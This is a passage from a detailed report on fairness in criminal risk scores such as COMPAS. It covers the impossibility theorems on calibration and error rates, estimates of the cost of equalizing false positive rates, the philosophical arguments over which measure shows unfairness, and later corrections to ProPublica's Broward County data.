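Chouldechova's equation concerns a yes-or-no label. A score with many levels can be calibrated within groups and still lack predictive parity at a particular cutoff, because the groups may be spread differently over the range of scores that each label covers, as they were in Broward. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions with predictive parity. The paper also proves that small calibration errors leave only a limited gap in PPV, at most 6 points if every score is within 3 points of the true rate.

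Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, did without a cutoff altogether. They considered any procedure that sorts people into bins and gives everyone in a bin the same probability of reoffending. They asked when it could meet three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Each bin's stated probability is correct for both groups.
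- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions generalize the requirement that groups have equal false positive and false negative rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a procedure can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if reoffending can be predicted perfectly.

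The core of the proof takes a few lines. Consider one group of N people, of whom μ will reoffend. In a calibrated bin labeled 30 percent, 30 of every 100 people reoffend, so the scores in the bin add up to the number of reoffenders in it. The same holds for every bin, and therefore the scores of the whole group add up to μ. Now let x be the average score of the people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. The total can also be written as

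(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Dividing by N, and writing p for the base rate μ/N, gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The odds of reoffending appear here as they do in Chouldechova's equation. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the odds differ, the same x and y can satisfy both groups' equations only when 1 − y is zero. Then y is 1 and x is 0, so prediction is perfect, with every reoffender scored at 100 percent and everyone else at zero. If the odds are equal, the two equations are identical and do not conflict.

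Suppose a calibrated score gave reoffenders of both races an average probability of 70 percent. At the Broward base rates, the average for defendants who did not reoffend would then be 32 percent for Black defendants (1.059 × 0.3) and 19 percent for white defendants (0.649 × 0.3). No adjustment to the formula could close that gap without giving up either calibration or the equal average for reoffenders.

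Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions at once, but do not guarantee it. The easiest way to meet them is to give everyone the base rate as a score, but a judge cannot use that score to tell who is riskier. The two invented towns in the first section met the conditions with a more informative score only because the tool performed identically in both.

The proof applies to any way of producing the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues allowed the procedure to randomize and assumed it had the true rate of reoffending for every combination of recorded facts. Their result also covers procedures that use race. A parole board that put its judgments into numbers would face the same limits as COMPAS.

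### How large the gap has to be

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even nearly meeting all three conditions, which might be good enough in practice, is possible only in situations close to one of the two exceptions. As the permitted violations shrink toward zero, either the base rates must approach each other or prediction must approach perfection. As they state it, the result does not specify how quickly that happens, so it does not show how close a tool could come to meeting all three conditions in a county with base rates of 51 and 39 percent.

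A more recent result supplies the missing quantity. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, assume only that a score is calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up the gaps between groups, both in average score among people with the same outcome and in outcome among people with the same score. Each gap counts for more where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The total must equal

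mean squared error × (the group's share of reoffenders − its share of non-reoffenders)

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not.

The Broward tables can serve as a test. Give everyone rated higher risk the 62 percent rate at which Black and white defendants with that label reoffended, and everyone rated low risk the corresponding 32 percent. The mean squared error is then 0.2262. Black defendants made up 66.3 percent of the reoffenders and 54.7 percent of the non-reoffenders, a difference of 0.1163. The total should therefore be 0.0263, and it is:

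| Gap, Black minus white | Size | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who did not reoffend | 0.064 | 0.132 | 0.0085 |
| Average score of people who reoffended | 0.059 | 0.104 | 0.0062 |
| Reoffending rate among those rated higher risk | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| Reoffending rate among those rated low risk | 0.061 | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

The 21-point difference in false positive rates corresponds here to a difference of only 6 points in average score, because the two labels stand for probabilities 30 points apart.

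A little over half of the total comes from unequal errors. The rest comes from Black defendants reoffending somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label. If Northpointe had made each label correspond to the same reoffending rate for both races without improving its accuracy, the first two rows would have accounted for the whole 0.0263. The average gap in score between Black and white defendants with the same outcome would have risen from about 6 points to 11.

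Elzayn and Goldin conclude that a more accurate score is also fairer in this sense, since halving the squared error would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one row to another, and one that makes the score less accurate increases the total. They also point out that the gaps can be positive or negative, so large gaps in opposite directions can cancel, and a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

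Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, who found that models can often satisfy several fairness criteria approximately if small violations are allowed, and that better models make this easier. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites similar experiments as evidence that the impossibility theorems often overstate the practical trade-off. That may be true where prediction is good or base rates are close, but neither was the case in Broward County.

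When base rates differ, some inequality is inevitable, but a better tool can make it smaller. ProPublica's December 2016 report on the theorems therefore overstated them in its headline, which called bias in risk scores "mathematically inevitable." If, in both groups, a higher-risk label were right 90 percent of the time and the tool still missed 37.4 percent of reoffenders, the false positive rates would be 7.4 percent for Black defendants and 4.5 percent for white defendants. The ratio would still be 1.63, but far fewer people would be wrongly labeled higher risk. The proofs also cannot show that a vendor built its tool as well as it could have.

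The theorems do not show that the base rates are correct. If arrests exaggerate the difference in how often Black and white defendants commit crimes, the theorems will still hold for the arrest data, but part of the conflict between the two measures will come from policing.

### Recent attempts to relax or extend the results

One way around the theorem is to separate the score from the decision. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, whose work Elzayn and Goldin summarize, showed that a score can be calibrated within groups while the yes-or-no decisions based on it have equal error rates. This is consistent with Chouldechova's result because, if the base rates differ, the decisions will generally lack predictive parity, as in the third row of the table of alternatives above. A decision to release would then imply a different chance of reoffending in each group, even though a given score implies the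 same chance in all of them.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) challenges the assumption that base rates stay fixed. In its model, people decide whether to obey a rule partly in response to how the authorities will classify them. The authorities can then design a classification that has both error-rate balance and predictive parity, even if the groups differ in how hard it is to comply and in the quality of the evidence about them. By Chouldechova's identity, such a classification must make the groups' base rates equal, unless its positive labels are always right. This approach might apply to areas such as tax enforcement, where people know the rules. It is harder to apply to COMPAS, because its weights are secret and it scores defendants after an arrest.

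Matsui Smola and Smola extend the conflict to three broad notions of fairness. The first requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups. The second requires this only among people with the same outcome. The third requires a given score to correspond to the same rate of reoffending in both groups. When the groups' base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of these requirements.

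The paper's main theorem, which gives it its title, does not even require different base rates. Many fairness tests compare the average of some quantity in two groups, such as the share of people a tool rates higher risk. If the groups' data differ in any way, some other quantity will have different averages in the two groups, no matter how many quantities a finite set of tests has found equal. The largest remaining difference shrinks as auditors add well-chosen tests, but it does not disappear. The theorem is a sound warning against certifying a tool as fair because it passed a fixed set of tests. It is less persuasive as a claim about unfairness, because the remaining difference might be in something nobody objects to. A slight difference in the groups' spread of ages would be enough for the theorem to apply.

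### What equal false positive rates would cost

If a county can choose which inequality to accept, it needs to know what it would give up with each choice. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimated those losses with the Broward data.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues began with a simple model of pretrial detention. Detaining someone who would have committed a violent crime brings a benefit of 1, and detaining anyone does harm equal to some fraction c of that benefit. Detention is then worthwhile exactly when a person's probability of violence exceeds c. This threshold does not depend on race, so the rule that does most for public safety for a given number of detentions has a single threshold for everyone. The researchers proved that if officials also require equal false positive rates, the best rule generally needs a different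 threshold for each group. For example, it might detain white defendants with at least a 10 percent chance of violence and Black defendants with at least a 20 percent chance.

For the estimate, the researchers selected 3,377 Black and white defendants whom they could follow for two years, and counted a new arrest for a violent crime as the outcome. They set the thresholds using their own model rather than the COMPAS scores. They trained it on everything in the file except race, and it reached an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. Each rule had to detain 30 percent of defendants, roughly the share with a COMPAS violence score of 5 or more. The researchers fitted the model and thresholds on 70 percent of the data, tested them on the other 30 percent, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

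With a single threshold, the rule detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to a violent arrest, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white ones. Removing these disparities had the following estimated costs:

| Requirement | Detainees the single threshold would have released | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
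|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Each rule detains 300 out of 1,000 defendants. To equalize false positive rates, the court would have to detain about 42 people it would otherwise release, and release 42 riskier people in their place. As a result, violent crime by released defendants would rise by 7 percent.

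Equal base rates would not necessarily remove the problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, but one had more high-risk people. Applying a single threshold to both led to more detentions and more false positives in that population.

The estimates depend on keeping the detention rate at 30 percent. A county could instead reduce the false positive rate for Black defendants by detaining fewer of them, without detaining more white defendants. That would reduce detention costs but probably lead to more crime. The model also treats all violent crimes as equally serious and all detentions as equally costly, and it leaves out long-term effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention supervision and social services as alternatives to detention, which might change the trade-off altogether.

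### The argument that the cost is overstated

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (*Indiana Law Journal*, June 2025), Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject the idea that making risk scores fairer leads to more crime. They argue that critics judge the effects of fairness by the wrong outcome. Courts care about violent crime, but the data record arrests, and police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. A model that becomes worse at predicting arrests may therefore be no worse at predicting crime.

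Cofone and Khern-am-nuai support this with an experiment on ProPublica's files. The main file has 60,789 observations, divided equally among the scores for recidivism, violence and failure to appear, so one person can account for several. They first estimated the effect of race on the scores, using weighting or matching to compare Black defendants with others who had similar characteristics, and found that Black defendants' scores were 12 to 19 percent higher. They describe this as a causal effect with criminal history held equal. But their list of variables, which includes age, sex, marital status and legal status, has no count of prior offenses, so differences in criminal records could explain some or all of the result.

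They then used software that generates a range of models, from the most accurate to the most equal. One run aimed at equal shares of low-risk labels, and another at equal error rates. Finally, they compared the models' labels with two-year reoffending for 1,244 people. Their tables count a low-risk label as "positive," contrary to the definition earlier in the article. In this report's terms, the results are:

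| Model | Rated higher risk | Did not reoffend but rated higher risk | Reoffended but rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, before adjustment | 300 | 90 | 231 |
| Adjusted for equal shares of labels | 23 | 3 | 421 |
| Second run, before adjustment | 431 | 141 | 151 |
| Adjusted for equal error rates | 219 | 39 | 261 |

The first adjustment came close to equality by rating almost everyone low risk, which, like giving everyone the same score, leaves a court with little information. The second still distinguished usefully between defendants and barely reduced overall accuracy, from 76.5 to 75.9 percent. It wrongly labeled 102 fewer people higher risk but rated 110 more reoffenders low risk. But it did not equalize the error rates for reoffending. The false positive rate was 7.5 percent for Black defendants and 2.7 percent for everyone else, and the false negative rates were 51 and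 72 percent, respectively.

The experiment also differs from the analysis by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who kept the number of detainees fixed and changed who was detained. In both of Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's runs, the adjusted model rates far fewer people higher risk, so the results do not separate the effect of greater equality from the effect of greater leniency.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument about arrests is stronger than their experiment. The 7 percent estimate is an increase in violent arrests. If arrests are biased, the increase in violent crime could be smaller, depending on how far arrests for violence differ from actual violence. They acknowledge that a fairness adjustment could correct too much or too little, but they had no data on unrecorded offenses to check whether it did.

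## Arguments over which measure shows unfairness

The theorems leave a county with a choice of inequalities but do not establish which of them is unfair. Philosophers and lawyers took up that question in the years after ProPublica's article, and they had to separate several complaints that the public debate had conflated. A critic of COMPAS may mean that the scores misjudge people, for example by overstating the risk of everyone in one group. Another may accept the scores as accurate but object that their errors fall mostly on one group. A third may object to any prediction of crime from past arrests, because it deepens an existing inequality. These complaints require different evidence, and one may apply to a tool when another does not.

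### The case for counting errors

ProPublica's numbers suggest an argument in four steps:

1. A person who will not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a higher-risk label.
2. The label exposes that person to a burden, such as jail before trial.
3. In Broward County, 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had the label, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who did not.
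4. It is unfair for the state to place undeserved burdens on a much larger share of one racial group than of another.

Most of the philosophical dispute concerns the last step. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, counts the philosopher David Gray Grant among those who have tried to re-establish error rates as a measure of fairness. Grant holds that fairness requires a revised version of equalized odds, another name for error-rate balance.

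Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues more cautiously that Northpointe's measure concerns what an official should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the official does. For example, a juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil suit. The evidence is the same, but convicting an innocent man is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, while the two possible mistakes in a civil suit are about equally bad.

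To see how a tool trades one kind of mistake for the other, Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In Broward County this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). It looks as if missing a reoffender counted as a worse mistake than wrongly labeling someone high risk when the defendant was Black, but as a lesser one when the defendant was white. A court would plainly be discriminating if it demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt against white defendants but only a balance of probabilities against Black ones. Unequal ratios might be a sign of a similar double standard.

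But Hellman concedes that the ratio of a court's mistakes depends on who is in the group as well as on the standard the court applies. If police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, a court applying its normal standard would release nearly all of them, and the ratio of its mistakes would differ from the ratio among people arrested on strong evidence. Hellman concludes that unequal ratios are a reason to look for unfairness but do not amount to unfairness by themselves.

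Her distinction between belief and action is also less sharp than it appears. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines that a score of 8 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 percent for Black defendants. A judge who does not know this detains everyone with an 8. Black defendants with that score then have a 40 percent chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20 percent for white defendants. Although the judge applied the same rule to everyone, the rule in effect held Black defendants to a harsher standard. Calibration therefore matters to fairness, because a false belief about a group can make the treatment of that group unfair.

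### People with coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a clearly fair predictor and then checks which fairness criteria it violates. Each person in a population randomly receives a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes into one of two rooms at random. The predictor uses the labeled chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50 percent. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

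Suppose the rooms fill up like this, and the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| | People | Chance on label | Prediction | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 12 | 75% | Heads | 9 |
| Room A | 8 | 12.5% | Tails | 1 |
| Room B | 10 | 60% | Heads | 6 |
| Room B | 10 | 40% | Tails | 4 |

Ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. If heads stands for reoffending, the usual measures come out as follows:

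| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All errors | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Share predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
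| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness. The predictor satisfies calibration within groups but violates the other ten, which are listed in this table. Because the predictor is perfectly fair, Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. His argument counts against ProPublica's case, and also against Northpointe's, since predictive parity is one of the ten.

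The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to dispute the example. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden which holds that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. The coin example differs from COMPAS because a coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, while COMPAS estimates a person's risk from how other people behaved.

Hedden anticipates part of this objection and offers a second version without coins, in which a calibrated tool scores real people with real criminal records who have been assigned to the rooms at random. The tool can still violate the criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room. But both versions depend mostly on the random assignment, which guarantees that being in a room has no effect on anyone's record. There is no such guarantee for race. A defender of error rates could fall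 back on the narrower claim that unequal rates are unfair when group membership has helped to shape the facts being scored.

Hedden would answer that the predictor is still fair, and that the unfairness then lies in society or in how officials use the predictions. The two sides therefore agree that something is unfair but disagree about what it is. The coin example still shows that unequal error rates cannot prove unfairness without further facts about the groups.

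### One threshold, different error rates

The rooms have different error rates because people in room A are further from the 50 percent cutoff. Everyone in room A is at least 25 points away from it, so the predictions are fairly safe. Everyone in room B is within 10 points of it, so mistakes are common.

Economists call the general problem *infra-marginality*. The margin is the point at which a decision changes. To test whether a court holds everyone to one standard, we would compare the least risky Black defendant it detains with the least risky white one. Error rates average over everyone on each side of the margin, including people far from it, so they depend on the whole distribution of risk in a group.

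Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show how this works in Broward County. In ProPublica's data, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offense. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk of such an arrest and supposed that a court detains anyone at 25 percent or above, which amounts to accepting four detentions to prevent one violent crime. A larger share of Black defendants is above that line, including a larger share of those who would not have been arrested again. To equalize the false positive rates at the least cost, the court would have to detain white defendants from 17 percent and Black defendants from 31 percent. (The paper's text attaches these figures to the opposite groups, but its conclusions require this order.)

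White defendants would then face a stricter standard than the court thinks right. Black neighborhoods might also be harmed if most of the violence committed by released Black defendants happens there.

Making risk estimates less accurate can also equalize false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel progressively degraded their estimates for Black defendants, which started with an AUC of 0.76, by grouping high-risk and low-risk people together. The false positive rate fell because fewer people stood out as risky. It matched the white rate once the AUC was down to 0.57, barely better than guessing, and the Black defendants still detained at that point were unlucky rather than especially dangerous.

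They also imagine that police begin arresting many more Black people for minor drug offenses. If this had added 1,000 Black defendants to ProPublica's table, all rated low risk and none rearrested, the group's false positive rate would have dropped from 45 percent (805 of 1,795) to 29 percent (805 of 2,795). COMPAS would have looked fairer because of a policy that harmed Black residents.

A single threshold is not always fair, however, because the risk estimates may be wrong and a mistake may harm some people more than others. Long, Corbett-Davies and Goel all allow that detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them. How much higher would depend on the extra harm, and there is no reason to expect the change to equalize the false positive rates.

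### Whether anyone would prefer the other group

Long considers the matter from the point of view of someone in the group with the higher false positive rate. In Long's example, a teacher grades papers from two class sections, and each paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives out 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and in both sections 80 percent of the Bs are correct. But 10 percent of the papers that deserved an A in Section 1 got a B (2 of 20), compared with 40 percent in Section 2 (4 of 10).

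Filbert, a Section 2 student who deserved an A and got a B, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert would have gained nothing by moving, and builds an argument on this:

1. A higher false positive rate in your group gives you no reason to wish you were in the other group.
2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of unfair procedure because of it.
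3. If nobody has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long then changes the example so that the teacher grades Section 1 more harshly. Now 3 of the 12 Bs given there are undeserved. The false positive rate in Section 1 is 15 percent, still far below the 40 percent in Section 2, yet Filbert should now prefer to stay in Section 2.

The example is less clear-cut than Long suggests, because only the B grade is equally reliable in both sections. In the original version, 2 of the 20 As in Section 1 go to papers that deserved a B, compared with 4 of the 10 As in Section 2. A larger problem is that the first premise holds only if Filbert would hand in the same paper whichever section he was in. That is a safe assumption about class sections, but a Black defendant who wonders how he would have scored if he were white may reasonably think that the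 police would have stopped him less often and that his record would be shorter.

Long could answer that this man's grievance is about policing, and that the man would have it even if the false positive rates were equal. That answer seems right. Long accepts that unequal rates can still be a symptom of a wrong. He adds that a high false positive rate may itself be harmful, since a community suffers when many of its harmless members are in jail.

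In his other argument, a higher-risk score brings a benefit. Suppose a county gave cash to everyone with such a score, hoping to keep them out of trouble. Equalizing the false positive rates would mean setting a higher cutoff for Black defendants, so some of them would lose the money while white defendants with the same score kept it. Since the label now brings a benefit, one might instead equalize the rates at which reoffenders wrongly miss out. But COMPAS missed 48 percent of white reoffenders and 28 percent of Black ones, so this would also shift money toward white defendants, and fairness does not seem to require either change.

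Long suggests that equal false positive rates appeal to us because they resemble a fair lottery. If we knew that 150 people were harmless and had to turn 30 of them away from a trip, each should have the same one-in-five chance of exclusion, regardless of sex. But a judge does not know which defendants are harmless, and can only weigh the risk each seems to pose.

### A calibrated score that discriminates

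These arguments do not count against calibration, but calibration is weak evidence that a score is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare the problem to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighborhoods. A bank could rate applicants by zip code alone and ignore their incomes. If Black and white residents of each zip code defaulted at the same rate, the ratings would be calibrated for both races, but the bank could still turn away reliable Black borrowers.

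The same trick works with defendants. Take an invented city with two neighborhoods. East has 400 Black and 100 white defendants, and West has 100 Black and 400 white. People with long criminal records reoffend 80 percent of the time and everyone else 10 percent, whatever their race. In East, 60 percent of each race have long records, and in West 40 percent do. A court detains anyone whose score is 50 percent or higher. It can buy a score based only on neighborhood or one based on the person's record:

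| | Neighborhood score | Record score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | East 52%, West 38% | Long record 80%, others 10% |
| People detained | 500 | 500 |
| Black and white people detained | 400 and 100 | 280 and 220 |
| Detainees who would reoffend | 260 | 400 |
| False positive rate, Black and white | 76% and 16% | 22% and 15% |

Both scores are calibrated for each race and have predictive parity. But when the court uses the neighborhood score, it detains 200 people who have a 10 percent chance of reoffending, most of them Black, and releases 200 who have an 80 percent chance, most of them white. Northpointe's defense of COMPAS would also justify this score. Nothing suggests that Northpointe did anything like this, but showing that a score is calibrated can't rule it out.

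The gap in false positive rates does serve as a warning here, since it is 60 points with the neighborhood score and 7 with the record score. This supports Hellman's view that error rates are grounds for an investigation. The low-risk people detained in East also have a complaint that does not depend on race, because the court ignored facts that would have freed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls this kind of complaint non-comparative and notes that some scholars would not consider it a matter of fairness.

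Northpointe used calibration to defend COMPAS's treatment of race, but COMPAS fails a calibration test when the groups are men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 in Broward County reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so by this standard COMPAS overstates women's risk.

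The remedy would be to take sex into account, as Wisconsin does, but this conflicts with the idea that a fair tool should ignore such traits. Hedden illustrates the same conflict with coins in two rooms. If all we know is that coins in room A land heads 10 percent of the time and those in room B 30 percent, only a predictor that uses the room can be calibrated for both rooms. Hedden would rather drop the requirement to ignore group traits than give up calibration. Hu objects that calibration by race or sex does not determine what a score means for a person who also belongs to many other groups.

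Some philosophers doubt that calibration is necessary for fairness. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that we do not usually call hiring unfairly biased for lacking calibration, and argues that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. But the reason may only be that nobody checks whether hiring decisions are calibrated. If an employer knew that its interview scores understated women's ability, most people would call it unfair to keep using them unadjusted.

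### Attempts to replace or reconcile the criteria

The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed a different test, base-rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates, so a tool may rate one group as riskier only to the extent that it is. Every score calibrated within groups passes, because its average in each group equals the base rate. The coin predictor also passes, with an average of 0.5 in both rooms.

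Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that this weaker test still conflicts with equal error rates. The conflict is easy to see if x and y again stand for the average scores of people who do not reoffend and people who do. A group with base rate p has an average score of

(1 − p)x + py = x + p(y − x)

Let x be the average risk score of people who do not reoffend, and y the average score of people who do. If x and y are the same in both groups, the gap between the groups' average scores is (y − x) times the gap between their base rates, which are the shares of people who reoffend. Base-rate tracking requires the two gaps to be equal, so either the base rates are the same or y − x is 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 1 means perfect prediction, with everyone who reoffends scoring 1 and everyone else scoring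 0.

For Broward County, base-rate tracking leads to the opposite conclusion from ProPublica's. If the two COMPAS labels again stand for risks of 62 and 32 percent, the average score is about 7 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, while the base rate is 12 points higher, so the labels, if anything, understate the difference. But base-rate tracking is an even weaker guarantee than calibration, because a tool could satisfy it while giving its lowest scores to the most dangerous people in each group.

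Others have tried to keep part of each side's position. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) weakens calibration in another way, to a criterion called Spanning, which is compatible with equalized odds. Hu lists Beigang's *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023) as an attempt at reconciliation. Any such attempt has to change either a criterion or the people it compares. For instance, an auditor could compare only Black and white defendants whose risks have the same distribution. Equal base rates would remove the conflict, but the audit would no longer show the difference in base rates that many critics of COMPAS find troubling.

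### Carrying past inequality forward

A tool could pass all of these tests and still deepen an existing inequality. Hellman cites the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who argues that racial inequality in past crime and arrest data will reappear in any prediction made from them, whatever the method. If the inequality in the data comes from biased policing, better data would help. Mayson proposes using only arrests for serious violent crime, which are probably more reliable. But if people in one group do commit more crimes because of how society has treated them, the data are already accurate, and better data would not solve the problem.

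Hellman calls the wrong in that second situation "compounding injustice." Suppose that prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them makes no factual mistake, but it uses one injustice as grounds for another harm. Hellman treats this as a reason to hesitate before using such information, but the board can still consider the safety of possible victims.

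The argument is persuasive, but it has little to do with error rates. An abused prisoner who would reoffend has the same complaint as one who would not, and equal error rates would help neither. Hellman's main remedy, more accurate tools, does not address this complaint either. She includes tools that use race to decide which other facts to count, since unstable housing, for example, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. She argues that American law permits more of this than designers assume, because not every use of a racial classification counts as treating people differently by race. Such a tool would make fewer mistakes, but it might also be better at identifying people whose risk comes from past mistreatment.

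An abstract in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020) questions whether the central problem is compounding an injustice a person has already suffered. It gives more weight to whether decisions will perpetuate patterns of unequal status and opportunity. On this view, the complaint is about consequences, and it also covers people who never suffered a particular injustice themselves. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, similarly urges researchers to measure how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare.

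Hedden agrees that such effects matter, but would often deal with them outside the algorithm. A city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour can compensate poorer people through the income tax instead of complicating the toll. A county could likewise keep an accurate score and change how it uses the score, or spend money to improve the conditions that produce crime. Where such measures are politically impossible, Hedden accepts that there may be good reason to alter or abandon a predictor that is fair in itself. Judging whether a given county has such a reason would require comparing what happens to its residents with and without the scores. The tables of scores and rearrests that ProPublica and Northpointe argued over don't allow that comparison.

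## Later checks of the Broward data: sample errors, a secret formula and arrests as the outcome

ProPublica's critics disputed what its tables meant, but they and most researchers who later used the data accepted the counts. In 2019 Matias Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, sorted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS score and found that the journalists had assembled the file incorrectly.

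### The 998 extra reoffenders

ProPublica's court records ended on April 1, 2016, so it could not have followed anyone scored after April 1, 2014 for a full two years. Of those people, it kept the ones who had reoffended and dropped the rest. For example, if two men were scored on September 1, 2014 and police arrested one of them in February 2015, he would enter the file as a reoffender. If the other had no new arrest by April 2016, ProPublica would leave him out because its records covered only 19 months after his score.

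As *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* shows, the file of 7,214 people includes 998 who were scored after the cutoff date, and all of them are reoffenders. Without them, 6,216 people remain and the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The other measures change as follows:

| Published → corrected | All defendants | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45% → 36% | 51% → 43% | 39% → 30% |
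| Positive predictive value | 61% → 52% | 63% → 55% | 59% → 49% |
| Share of low-risk labels that were right | 69% → 76% | 65% → 73% | 71% → 78% |
| False positive rate | 32% → 32% | 45% → 45% | 23% → 23% |
| False negative rate | 37% → 37% | 28% → 28% | 48% → 49% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it covers only people who did not reoffend and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes, because 62 percent of the 998 reoffenders it removes had a higher-risk label, compared with 63 percent of the other reoffenders.

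ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after its mistake is corrected. Northpointe's defense is slightly weaker, because the gap in positive predictive value grows from about 4 points to 6. Black defendants labeled higher risk reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label, about half of whom did not reoffend.

The correction weakens ProPublica's later argument more. ProPublica had argued that COMPAS underestimated reoffending among white defendants because it flagged fewer of them than went on to reoffend. In the corrected data, COMPAS flagged about 32 percent of white defendants and 30 percent reoffended, so the supposed underestimate came from the extra reoffenders in the uncorrected data. Among Black defendants, COMPAS flagged about 57 percent and 43 percent reoffended.

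Barenstein's cutoff only partly corrects the sample. ProPublica did not count time in jail or prison toward the two years, so some non-reoffenders are missing because they were serving long sentences for the original offense. About 88 percent of the non-reoffenders scored in mid-January 2014 had two years at liberty before the records ended, compared with 71 percent of those scored around April 1. An earlier cutoff would treat reoffenders and non-reoffenders more equally, though Barenstein found that it made little difference to the results.

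ProPublica also dropped from the file the 756 people with the highest identification numbers, for no known reason. It calculated ages as of April 2016, when it collected the records, so the file lists everyone as older than they were when COMPAS scored them.

### An attempt to work out the formula

Age strongly affects a COMPAS score, though perhaps not in the way Northpointe's manual suggests. The manual's formula multiplies age by a fixed weight, so each extra year should lower the raw score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tested this on the Broward scores in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*.

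Rudin, Wang and Coker looked for the lowest raw score at each age. That score should belong to someone with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one, because nothing else in the formula can lower a score. These lowest scores lie on a curve that is steep for young people and flattens later, whereas the printed formula would put them on a straight line. In a 2018 preprint, they estimated that aging from 18 to 21 lowers the violence score by about 0.6, while aging from 55 to 65 lowers it by only 0.25.

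This is a problem for ProPublica's regression because it groups ages into broad bands. On the reconstructed curve for general recidivism, a man of 44 scores about 0.7 lower than an otherwise identical man of 26 in the same band, so the regression may have attributed some of the effect of youth to race.

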